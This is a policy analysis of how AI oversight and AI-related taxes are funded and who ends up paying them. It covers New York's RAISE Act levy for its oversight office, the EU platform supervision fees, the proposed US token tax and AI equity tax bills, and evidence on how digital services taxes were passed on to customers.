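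The first fees, set in November 2023, were meant to raise about €45 million. Meta said it owed €11 million for Facebook and Instagram. Its limit was 0.05% of its 2022 net income of $23.2 billion, which is $11.6 million, or about €11 million at that year's exchange rate, so Meta had reached its limit or come very close to it. Google probably owed more, because it ran five of the 19 services on the first list and had a limit of about $30 million. TikTok disputed its bill.

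Amazon, Snap and Pinterest had all lost money in 2022, so their fees were capped at zero. The German fashion retailer Zalando had made a profit of only about €17 million, which limited its fee to less than €9,000. Amazon then reported a profit of $30 billion for 2023, which raised its cap from zero to about $15 million, although the work of supervising its shop had hardly changed.

Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users or needed more supervision, leaving other companies to make up the difference. The complaint has some merit, because net income depends on a company's investments and accounting choices as well as its ability to pay, and fast-growing companies often report losses for years. The same problem would arise in AI, where some of the companies that most need supervision are spending heavily on computing.

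Under the European limit, the three firms above would pay only half of the regulator's $20 million budget, and taxpayers would have to cover the rest. Firms A and B would pay nothing because they lost money. Firm C would take on as much of their shares as the rule allows, but its limit is 0.05% of $20 billion, or $10 million. The Commission avoided this problem because several of the companies it supervises, such as Apple and Microsoft, are extremely profitable. New York could not rely on that if its list consisted mainly of companies that do little besides AI.

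Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's decisions setting their fees, and the EU's General Court annulled those decisions on procedural grounds on September 10, 2025. It held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Commission had put it in the individual decisions it sent to each company. The court left those decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, so the companies did not get their money back immediately.

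The Commission responded that the court had found nothing wrong with the principle or the amount of the fee. It called the change a formal correction and promised a delegated act, followed by new decisions for each company. Without an appeal, it had until about November 2026 to make the change. The ruling did not require it to drop the limit or start charging companies that lose money.

New York's courts are not bound by any of this, but the department could face a similar objection. The Act does not specify how to calculate each company's share, though it separately authorises DIGIT to make rules. If the department billed companies using its own formula without first adopting a regulation, a company with a large bill could argue that the formula was a general rule made without the public notice and comment that state law requires. The department avoided that risk with virtual currency firms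 by adopting a formal regulation in April 2023, about a year after the legislature gave it the power to charge them. If the AI regulation takes as long, the first final bills may not arrive until 2028.

### Could users end up paying?

For now, the fee is too small to noticeably affect prices. In the example, $20 million is 0.02% of the three firms' combined AI sales of $100 billion. Even if they passed the whole fee on to customers, a $200 monthly subscription would cost 4 cents more, and a million tokens priced at $10 would cost a fifth of a cent more. The real figures are of the same order. If Anthropic alone paid for all of DIGIT, the $10.4 million would equal about 0.03% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

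The sharing rule also affects whether a company has any reason to raise its prices. An equal share gives it none because it is a fixed cost. A share based on profit also gives it none, since the company keeps nearly all of any extra profit. A share based on revenue grows with each sale, but less than proportionally, because the total charge is fixed and the company's extra sales also increase total revenue. Firm A has 60% of the revenue, so an extra dollar of sales raises its fee by 0.02% of a dollar, reduced by 60%. That is 0.008 cents, too little to give it a reason to change its prices.

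Shareholders therefore pay most of the charge. A profitable company can usually deduct a regulatory fee from its taxable income, so at the federal rate of 21%, a $20 million bill would cost Firm C's owners $15.8 million and the US Treasury $4.2 million. Firms A and B would get the same relief only later, if they made enough profit to use their losses.

The calculation could change if many governments copied New York. Fifty states that each collected $20 million a year from the same three firms would raise $1 billion, or 1% of the firms' combined sales. Customers might notice if the firms passed this on, but an extra $2 on a $200 subscription would still be less than the value some of them lose when a filter sends their work to a weaker model.

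The law's other costs are likely to exceed the fee. Companies must pay their own staff to write the frameworks, assess the risks and report incidents, which the fee does not cover. Hochul has said she wants to build on the Act. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026), a proposed second version would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power they use. The audits would be another mostly fixed cost for developers. A limit on computing power could reduce what they can sell, and the scarcity could raise prices in a way that no plausible fee would.

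### Taxpayers as the alternative

The US and British governments fund similar work from general taxation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and develops standards. Its funding is capped at $10 million, slightly less than the budget of New York's office, which has no testing laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does its own technical research and tests models before release, had about £66 million for 2025–26, or about £1.70 for each of the country's roughly 39 million income tax payers.

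The argument for charging the companies is that they create the risk and the need for supervision, while most taxpayers have no say in what they build. But everyone benefits from fewer disasters, including people who never use AI, so a general tax would also be a reasonable way to pay for oversight. The amounts are too small for fairness to matter much to any individual, and the more important question is who gains influence over the regulator by controlling its money.

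The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that supervised savings banks and was funded by their fees, is the usual example of the danger of relying on industry money. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the 2008 financial crisis reported in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The agency's examiners had found serious problems at the bank year after year, but the agency rarely forced it to fix them, and Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. The fees were only part of the explanation, since the agency also believed in light supervision. But banks could choose their regulator by changing their type of charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the agency in 2007, so a strict supervisor risked losing income to a lenient one.

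New York's payers have less leverage. Anthropic can't choose another state's office in place of DIGIT while its models operate in New York, and it must pay even if it dislikes the supervision. Under the revenue rule, though, Firm A would supply 60% of the money, several times Washington Mutual's share, and the office might worry about what would happen if the company sued or left. With equal shares, Firm A would supply a third.

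The companies charged under the RAISE Act have no formal say in how DIGIT spends their money or how quickly it works. Drug companies, by contrast, have paid fees since 1992 that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before their deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the agency disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, the danger came from the deadlines attached to the fees, and the RAISE Act includes no such deal.

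Dependence on yearly budgets has already affected DIGIT in New York. Legislators gave it less than half of what Hochul requested, and the Senate's report includes no explanation. Asrow (2026), testifying as the department's acting head in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, had described DIGIT as a stand-alone office with the department's support. In earlier testimony published by the New York State Assembly, the department said that assessments on the companies it regulates pay for all its work and that it receives nothing from the state's General Fund. This industry money still didn't protect DIGIT from politics, because the companies only reimburse the department, and the legislature decides how much it may spend. To make the office independent of the yearly budget, the legislature would have to let it keep and spend the fees without annual approval, or fix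 the amount for several years.

The federal government also threatens the levy. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court blocked the Act, the levy would presumably stop too, and New York would have to pay DIGIT's staff from taxes or let them go. The federal center does not rely on a levy, but it depends on Congress for its money and on the administration for its purpose. It was set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a mandate centred on standards, national security and American competitiveness.

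The yearly budget looks like a greater danger to an office of DIGIT's size than the developers that pay its fee. Those developers are powerful, but they can't lawfully withhold the fee, and the sums are trivial to them. They have more to gain from weakening the law through lobbying or the courts, which they could do just as easily if taxpayers funded the office. Taxpayer-funded bodies can depend on the companies too. The British institute and the US center have relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release, and a company that dislikes their findings can become less cooperative. New York's office has far less technical capacity than the British institute, but it has the legal power to demand documents and to fine a large developer that doesn't provide them.

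## The token tax bill in the US Congress

New York's fee is too small to change what anyone pays for AI. A bill in the US House of Representatives would collect more than a hundred times as much from AI companies and spend the money on jobs, with none set aside for safety.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) on August 6, 2026. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), lists two other Democrats as original sponsors and shows that the bill went to two committees, including Ways and Means, which handles taxes. The House has not voted on it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Casar will probably have to introduce it again.

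### What the bill would tax

The legal payers would be companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT), sell access to them or modify them, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Each year, a company would work out two amounts and pay the larger:

tax = the larger of (2% × market value of its tokens) and (3% × its revenue from AI services)

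The revenue figure includes some transactions with affiliated companies, presumably so that a group can't avoid the tax by selling AI to itself cheaply. Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax* that the double test is meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by changing what they call a token.

A company that sells every token at the market price would always pay the 3% of revenue, because its revenue equals the value of its tokens. A company pays the 2% of token value only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers paid for them. Suppose a company earns $40 billion from customers who pay by the token and $20 billion from subscribers, whose use would have cost $60 billion at the metered price. Its revenue is $60 billion, and 3% of that is $1.8 billion. Its tokens are worth $100 billion, and 2% of that is $2 billion,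 so it pays $2 billion. Once a company is paying the 2%, every free conversation adds to its tax, which gives it a reason to tighten the limits on free use.

Accounts of the bill differ on which tokens it would tax. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to the tokens that companies sell, while PolicyRisk refers to the tokens they process. If the tax covers only tokens sold, free use may be exempt. That would matter a great deal to Google, which doesn't charge for the AI answers in its search results.

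Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) how anyone would identify one token. The question matters less under this bill than under a tax on the number of tokens, because a company that packed twice as much text into each token and charged double would owe the same 2%. Putting a market value on tokens that nobody bought separately would be harder.

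All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing, infrastructure and local news. The jobs would provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health cover and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training. A university might use a research grant to hire people who study AI, but the bill reserves no money for testing models, supervising developers or compensating people injured by AI.

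### Open models

Developers of open-weight models often have little revenue to tax. According to the sponsors' announcement, a company that deploys one of these models would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

That condition will be hard to apply. A company that fires 50 clerks and installs a model is an easy case. A company that stops replacing clerks who leave has also cut its workforce costs, and a start-up that never hires any has, in a sense, done the same. To tax these companies, the government would have to guess how many people they would otherwise have employed.

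The rule also favours open models. A business that uses a closed model bears its share of the tax through the price even if it cuts no jobs, while one that runs an open model pays only if it cuts jobs. It then pays on a smaller amount, since open models are much cheaper. Work that costs $10 on a closed model would be taxed 30 cents. The same work might cost $1 on an open model and be taxed 2 cents, if the token measure applied.

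### A rate that follows unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is at 5% or less. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is no job for them. Above 5%, formulas in the bill raise both rates.

*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), an article that preceded the bill, cites the US Universal Service Fund as a model. The fund charges telephone companies to subsidise service for poorer households, and the government resets the rate every quarter to raise the amount it needs. Most companies add the charge to their customers' bills as a separate line. The rate has climbed from about 6% in 2000 to more than 30%, largely because the phone revenue it applies to has shrunk.

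The AI tax would rise whatever caused the unemployment. U-4 passed 10% in 2009 because of a financial crisis, and a similar slump would make AI more expensive for businesses that were already short of money. However, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

The sponsors published no revenue estimate with their announcement. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* collects reactions from several think tanks, none of which includes a revenue estimate. There also seems to be no published estimate of how much of the tax would be passed on to customers.

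By a rough estimate, the tax would replace few lost jobs at its starting rate. If an employer replaces a worker with $20,000 of AI services a year, the 3% tax brings in $600. If a public job costs $80,000 a year, including health cover, the tax from 133 replaced workers would pay for one new job. At ten times the rate, it would still take 13. Revenue would grow as AI replaced more people, as Casar says, but much more slowly than the need for jobs. Gordon and Patel, whom Leddy quotes, also expect a specific tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope.

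### Fifty cents or 3%?

Other people have proposed simpler taxes. The accounting firm Eide Bailly lists the investor Mark Cuban among those who would tax tokens. He has suggested a per-unit tax, a fixed sum for each unit sold, of less than 50 cents per million tokens. The others are percentage taxes, which take a share of the price.

*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* (Weinberg) proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges, with the money locked away until Congress knows what displaced workers need. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo, which would pay the surcharge as a buyer of AI. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it, and said this was not in his economic interest. But a tax on every seller is much easier to pass on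 to customers than a cost that Anthropic bears alone, so it might cost the company's owners less than it seems.

The table shows the tax on a million tokens from a cheap model and from an expensive one, using 50 cents for Cuban's rate.

| Proposal | Model priced at $0.50 | Model priced at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban, 50 cents per million tokens | $0.50 (100%) | $0.50 (2%) |
| Weinberg, 10% of token charges | $0.05 | $2.50 |
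| Amodei, 3% of revenue | $0.015 | $0.75 |
| H.R. 10044, 3% of service revenue | $0.015 | $0.75 |

Cuban's tax would double the price of the cheap model and barely change the price of the expensive one. The expensive model would then cost about 25 times as much as the cheap one, down from 50 times. This would push some customers towards larger models, which generally use more electricity per token. A percentage tax would leave the ratio at 50.

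A per-unit tax would also fall heavily on work that involves a lot of reading. Sellers usually charge much less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and less still for text it has recently processed. If a programming agent rereads 10 million tokens of code at 50 cents per million and writes 100,000 tokens at $25 per million, the bill is $7.50. Cuban's tax would add $5.05, Weinberg's 75 cents and Amodei's about 23 cents.

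The gap widens as tokens get cheaper. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, says token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. That figure probably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, since the best models have not become cheaper nearly that fast. But even a slower fall would soon make a 50-cent tax a larger share of the price.

If customers spend a fixed total on AI, as Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of just above 1 roughly implies, and sellers pass on the whole tax, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens takes about 5% of customers' spending at a pre-tax price of $10 per million. It takes a third at $1 and 83% at 10 cents. The tax reduces use by the same proportion, so at 10 cents customers would buy only a sixth of the tokens they would buy without it. Weinberg's surcharge would take 9% of spending and reduce use by 9% at every price.

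The AI Daily Brief adds that lowering a per-unit tax in line with prices would make its revenue collapse. This is true only if people don't use more AI as it gets cheaper. If total spending on AI stays the same, a tax that tracks the price brings in steady revenue, but it is then effectively a percentage tax.

### Who would end up paying

Casar wrote in his May article that the tax should be "levied on AI providers, not consumers". Congress can require providers to pay the tax, but the market determines how much of the cost they pass on to consumers.

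The earlier examples of a $1 tax can be reworked for the 3% rate. On a batch of tokens priced at $10, the tax is about 30 cents. In the competitive market, the price rises by 23 cents. The monopolist with linear demand raises it by only 8 cents. Because it keeps 97 cents of each dollar, it sets its price as if its cost had risen from $5 to about $5.15, and it passes on half of that increase. The monopolist facing a constant elasticity of 2 raises its price by 31 cents, which is the whole tax. So customers might pay anywhere from a quarter of the tax to all of it.

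Individual subscribers might not see a price rise. Adding 3% to a $20 plan would bring it to $20.60, and a company that prefers round prices may lower the plan's usage limits slightly instead. Free users would see tighter limits or more advertising, if the tax affected them at all.

Businesses would pay more of the tax because they buy more tokens. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, most of whom are presumably businesses. They would recover some of the cost from their own customers. If a law firm spends 5% of its budget on AI and the developer passes on the full 3%, the firm's costs rise by 0.15%. Its clients are unlikely to notice, but across the economy these small increases could add up to most of the tax.

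Developers' shareholders bear most of the tax that customers don't pay, though staff and chip suppliers may bear a little. A company that makes 6 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would lose half its profit if it absorbed the tax, and a company that makes a loss would still owe it. Casar sees taxing loss-making companies as an advantage over a tax on profits, because employers may fire people long before AI companies become profitable.

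### The payroll tax argument

Supporters also say the current tax system rewards automation. An employer pays tax on wages but not on the AI that replaces a worker, and Casar calls the difference "functionally a tax break". Bill Gates has made a similar case for taxing tokens and robots.

The argument has some force for government budgets. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI replaces many workers, the government will lose revenue just as more people need help.

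A 3% tax does little to remove the incentive to automate. An employer pays 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, or $6,120 for a worker earning $80,000. If $20,000 of AI services can do the job, the tax on them is $600, about a tenth of the payroll tax the employer saves. Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches the rate employers pay in payroll taxes, but 10% of $20,000 is only $2,000. Matching the $6,120 would take a rate of about 31%. The employer's tax savings from automating may be smaller than this, though, because many economists think workers bear much of the payroll tax through lower wages.

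A second argument for a token tax is that it would be easy to collect. AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, so the government could use the same records. This would work well for metered sales, less well for subscriptions and free services, where no invoice gives the value of the tokens, and worst for models that businesses run on their own computers.

### Should the tax cover business use?

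Many economists accept a tax on AI services sold to consumers but object to taxing the tokens that businesses buy. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view, in two stages. In the first, AI does more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing consumption. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for themselves, so governments have to tax the systems' capital directly. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate on that capital is about 4% a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

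A token tax suits the first stage if it applies only to final use. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots and exempt AI used in manufacturing or research. Taxes on computers and robots belong mostly to the second stage.

The case for exempting businesses rests on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that under certain conditions a government should not raise revenue in a way that changes how companies make things. For example, a company might process its invoices with either $100 of tokens or $102 of conventional software. Without a tax, it buys the tokens. A 3% tax raises their cost to $103, so it buys the software. The company wastes $2 and the government collects nothing. A sales tax on the company's finished product would raise money without changing how it processes invoices.

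Taxes on business purchases can also accumulate. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company and adds the 3% tax, making $103. The software company adds $100 of its own work and sells the result as an AI service. If it also counts as a seller of access to a model, it charges 3% on $203, and the customer pays $209.09. The government collects $9.09, whereas a single 3% sales tax on the final $200 would have raised $6. A company that did everything itself would owe tax once, so large companies have an incentive to buy less from others. A value-added tax avoids this by letting each business reclaim the tax it paid on its purchases.

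Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, makes the same objection to taxes on computing power, which raise costs for drug companies, weather forecasters and everyone else who depends on it. He accepts that a token tax with an exemption for businesses is an ordinary sales tax, but the published accounts of H.R. 10044 mention no such exemption, so his objection applies to the bill. He adds that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. The loss is probably small at 3%, but at 30%, which the bill might approach if unemployment rose far enough, it would be about a hundred times as large, for at most ten times the revenue.

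When the *New York Times* put the objection to Casar, he replied that taxing AI directly raises more money as AI spreads, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. This explains why he prefers a token tax to a profits tax but doesn't address the wasted $2. He gives a better answer in his May article, where he accepts that the tax may slow the adoption of AI by big companies and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. He also proposed a higher rate for big corporations than for individuals, the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

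Korinek's own research gives this answer some support. Korinek and Lockwood describe his work with Joseph Stiglitz, which found that when redistribution is costly, a government may do better by discouraging technologies that replace workers, even if this reduces efficiency. They say similar reasoning holds for token taxes. But a token tax is a crude way to steer technology, because it taxes AI that replaces a nurse at the same rate as AI that helps one. The case for steering also weakens once human labour has lost most of its value.

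The disagreement is therefore partly about whether fast automation does harm that employers don't pay for. If it does, the tax is partly meant to change how companies work; otherwise, the government could help the same workers more cheaply with money from a broader tax. Exempting businesses would also remove most of the revenue, at least from a company with Anthropic's mix of customers. Korinek and Lockwood's paper covers only taxes meant to raise revenue, not those meant to discourage harm, including catastrophic harm, so it is no argument against a charge on dangerous activity. Korinek discloses that he holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

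### Would customers switch to foreign models?

Critics expect a tax on American AI companies to help their foreign competitors. The AI Daily Brief predicts that US businesses would send more of their requests to providers abroad. Albrecht expects a tax on computing power to push model training towards Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes.

The tax could favor foreign sellers if it applied according to the seller's location rather than the customer's. A tax on every company that sells to Americans, wherever it is based, would give foreign sellers no advantage as long as they paid it, but collecting it from a small provider abroad could be difficult. Open models are even harder to tax, because an American business can download a Chinese model and run it in the United States. Under H.R. 10044, that business would owe nothing unless it cut its workforce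 costs.

Customers who still choose Claude although Moonshot charges half as much for a competing model probably won't leave over the starting rate of 3%. A much higher rate during a recession could drive them away. Cuban's tax would do more damage at the cheap end of the market, where a foreign seller that avoided it could charge half as much as an American one. Casar responds that he is "not interested in a race to the bottom" with China.

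### Sanders's tax on shares

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make AI companies hand over part of their ownership. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists the bill as still with the Senate Finance Committee. The idea came from an article by two law professors, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. The findings in U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* justify the tax by calling AI a public resource that gets its value from humanity's books, songs, code and ideas.

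The tax would apply to companies with gross receipts above $200 million from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) says this could include Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. Each company would pay a one-time 50% tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company.

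This should affect prices much less than a token tax. Issuing shares costs the company no cash and, like a fixed cost, gives it no reason to change its prices. The loss falls on the people who own the company when the tax takes effect, including founders, staff paid in shares and any pension funds that have invested. Korinek and Lockwood also find that an unexpected tax on existing capital does less economic damage than a continuing tax on its normal returns. But they consider such a tax impractical, because investors would fear another one.

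Investors would have good reason to worry in this case because, according to Reason, the bill also taxes shares issued later, so the government keeps its half. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion after the first tax, with the government and private owners holding $5 billion each, and it then sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre. It must give the government an equal number of shares free. The company is now worth $11 billion, of which the government holds $5.5 billion, the new investors $1 billion and the earlier private owners $4.5 billion. Raising $1 billion has cost the earlier owners $500 million. They would prefer to borrow or to build less, and building less could eventually make AI scarcer and more expensive for users.

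Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion at current valuations and pay each American about $1,000 a year. These figures are consistent, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. For the government's half of the shares to earn $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, more than the whole S&P 500 paid in 2024. Many AI companies pay no dividends. The valuations might also fall once investors knew that the government would take half of any new shares.

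Sanders's payments to the public would not fund AI safety, and neither would Casar's jobs. But Sanders's bill could affect safety by giving the government shares in the companies. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and appoint representatives to each company's board in proportion to the government's stake, which would give it a say in decisions such as how long to test a model before release.

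## What happened to prices under digital services taxes

Casar's tax is still a bill, but several countries have taxed large technology companies' sales similarly for years. A digital services tax takes a percentage of online platforms' revenue from users in a country, whether or not they make a profit. The UK charges 2%, while France, Italy and Spain charge 3%. Austria charges 5%, but only on online advertising. Turkey cut its rate from 7.5% to 5% in early 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple updates App Store pricing and developer payouts across multiple markets*.

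The governments wanted big technology companies to pay more tax. Profit taxes work badly when a company's main assets are software and brands, because the company can move those assets on paper to a low-tax country. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that digital businesses paid an effective tax rate of 9.5%, against 23.2% for traditional ones. Project DisCo's *French consumers and firms will pay most of French digital tax* reports that France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, promised that "no individual and no service user will be affected".

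The British tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies to groups that earn more than £500 million from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from UK users. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) found that it raised £358 million in its first year, 30% more than the £275 million forecast, and that five groups paid about 90% of this. The forecast had assumed that companies would try to reduce their bills, but the tax authority saw no sign that they had. Thirteen of the 18 groups that paid the tax owed more under it than in corporation tax. The tax raised £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). These figures cover only what the companies legally paid, and they may have recovered the money from their customers.

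In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). EU governments are still considering a 3% tax across the bloc, which would raise about €5 billion a year but needs the approval of all 27 members (The Irish Times, *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement*, 2026). Negotiators plan to discuss the detailed law in 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*, 2026).

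### What the companies did

Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills for advertisements seen in each of these countries, so a German company that advertises in Austria pays the Austrian surcharge. The table combines Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*, which covers its main advertising service, with its *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, which covers another service and gives the rates from January 2027.

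| Country | Tax rate | Google's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% since November 2020 |
| UK | 2% | 2% since November 2020 |
| France | 3% | 2% since May 2021, 3% from January 2027 |
| Italy | 3% | 2% at first, 2.5% since July 2024, 3% from January 2027 |
| Spain | 3% | 2% at first, 3% since July 2024 |
| Turkey | 7.5%, then 5% | 5% at first, 7% from July 2024, later 4.5%, 2.25% from January 2027 |
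| Canada | 3%, since repealed | 2.5% from October 2024 to June 2025 |

The surcharges have not always covered the tax. If Google sells €100 of advertising in France and adds 2%, it takes in €102 and owes 3% of that, or €3.06 (assuming the surcharge counts as taxable revenue). The surcharge therefore recovers about two-thirds of the tax. In Austria, the 5% surcharge recovers about 95%.

Amazon raised the fees it charges businesses to sell through its website in France after the French tax passed, and announced a 2% rise in the UK from September 2020, according to the Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax*. In October 2024 it moved these increases into a separate "digital services fee". Amazon's notice to sellers, *Change to digital services tax charges from October 1*, gives the example of a British business selling a £15 item. Amazon takes £2.25 for the sale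 and £3.30 for storage and delivery, and 2% of those fees is about 11p, or 0.7% of the price.

In March 2026 Amazon extended a 3% fee to more sellers, including British businesses that sell in its French, Italian and Spanish stores. One seller, replying to Amazon's *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*, complained that a small business is exempt from the tax until it reaches £25 million but pays Amazon's fee on every sale. The seller added that Amazon could collect far more from the fee than it owes in tax. Amazon's first £25 million of UK revenue is also exempt, but this saves the whole group at most £500,000 a year, so any profit from it would be small.

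Apple passed part of the cost of digital services taxes on to app developers. In 2020 it left App Store prices unchanged in France, Italy and the UK but calculated developers' proceeds on the price after tax, according to a notice reproduced by iClarified. If Apple deducts the tax first and then takes a 30% commission, the developer bears 70% of the deduction and Apple 30%. In Turkey, where the tax was 7.5%, Apple raised customer prices. It reduced developers' proceeds again in 2023, when it began applying Spain's 3% tax, 9to5Mac reported. Adjustments can also increase proceeds, and Apple's *Upcoming tax changes for podcasts* (2021) lists a change after Italy's effective rate fell.

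### Why a surcharge does not settle who pays

An advertiser that pays Google's surcharge can recover it by raising its own prices, or it can make Google bear the tax by buying less advertising. Suppose an Austrian shop has €100 a month for advertising. If it buys €100 of advertisements and pays the €5 surcharge as well, the shop or its customers bear nearly all of the tax. If it keeps its total spending at €100, it buys about €95 of advertisements and pays the rest as the surcharge. Google still receives €100, but it owes €5 of that in tax and keeps €95.

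In the second case the shop may still get as much advertising as before for its €100, because Google sells much of its advertising by auction. If every advertiser lowers its bids by the same proportion and the number of advertising slots stays the same, prices fall enough to offset the surcharge. Google then bears the whole tax, although every invoice shows a surcharge. One of the payment models in Display & Video 360 automatically takes the surcharge out of the advertiser's budget.

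Amazon's sellers can similarly raise their prices, accept smaller profits or stop selling a product. Only data on fees and prices can show which of these happened.

### Forecasts and measurements

The best-known figures come from a March 2019 forecast by the consultancy Deloitte and its French affiliate Taj, made before France had passed its tax. They predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the cost, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the technology companies only 5%. Bloomberg Tax's *French Digital Tax Will Be Borne by Consumers, Tax Advisers Say* (2019) names the client as the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which had an interest in that conclusion.

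Langenmayr and Muddasani later used actual prices, taken from 14 of Amazon's published price lists from December 2017 to February 2022. The lists covered storage and delivery fees in France, Italy, Spain, the UK and Germany, which served as the comparison because it has no digital services tax. In their 2025 draft, they estimated that Amazon's fees rose by about half the tax on average, but other statistical methods gave larger estimates. In their 2026 revision, they conclude that fees in most countries rose by roughly the full amount of the tax.

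In the 2025 draft, results vary by country. Fees rose by 2.5% in France, 2.4% in Spain and 1.6% in Italy, which all had a 3% tax, though the Italian rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the UK, fees rose by 6.8%, although the tax was only 2%. Amazon described its British increase as 2%, so most of the 6.8% probably had other causes. The British tax began in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting deliveries.

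The researchers suggest that Amazon absorbed the tax in Italy to stay competitive there, but Amazon's 2024 notice points to a simpler explanation. Amazon said it had added the French and British taxes to both its selling and delivery fees, but the Italian and Spanish taxes only to its selling fees. The researchers had no data over time on selling fees, so they could have missed a tax that Italian sellers paid through those fees. If Amazon's account is right, the rise in Spanish delivery fees had some other cause.

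The researchers compared the prices of identical products sold by independent businesses, whose fees to Amazon are subject to the tax, and by Amazon itself, whose own sales are not. After the taxes began, the independent sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% more than Amazon's, depending on the country. For a typical product, the difference was €0.25 to €0.53 in France and £0.12 to £0.25 in the UK. Shoppers paid 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax that Amazon owed in France, Spain and the UK, and 0.2 to 1.1 times in Italy.

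The higher figures are hard to attribute to the tax alone. On Amazon's £15 item, the British tax comes to 0.7% of the price, and a 3% tax on the same fees would come to 1.1%. The researchers suggest that rounding, changes in other fees and sellers' pricing strategies explain the rest. They also found that book prices did not respond in France and Spain, where the law fixes the prices of new books, while other prices rose. This fits sellers passing on higher costs when the law lets them, but any other increase in Amazon's fees would have produced the same pattern.

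*Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai 2021), a study of ordinary fee increases, suggests that shoppers bear a smaller share. Tsai followed individual sellers through two Amazon fee rises that affected only some products. Sellers passed about 45% of the increase on to consumers and bore the rest. Langenmayr and Muddasani could see only the lowest price offered for each product, not which seller offered it, so they could not follow individual sellers.

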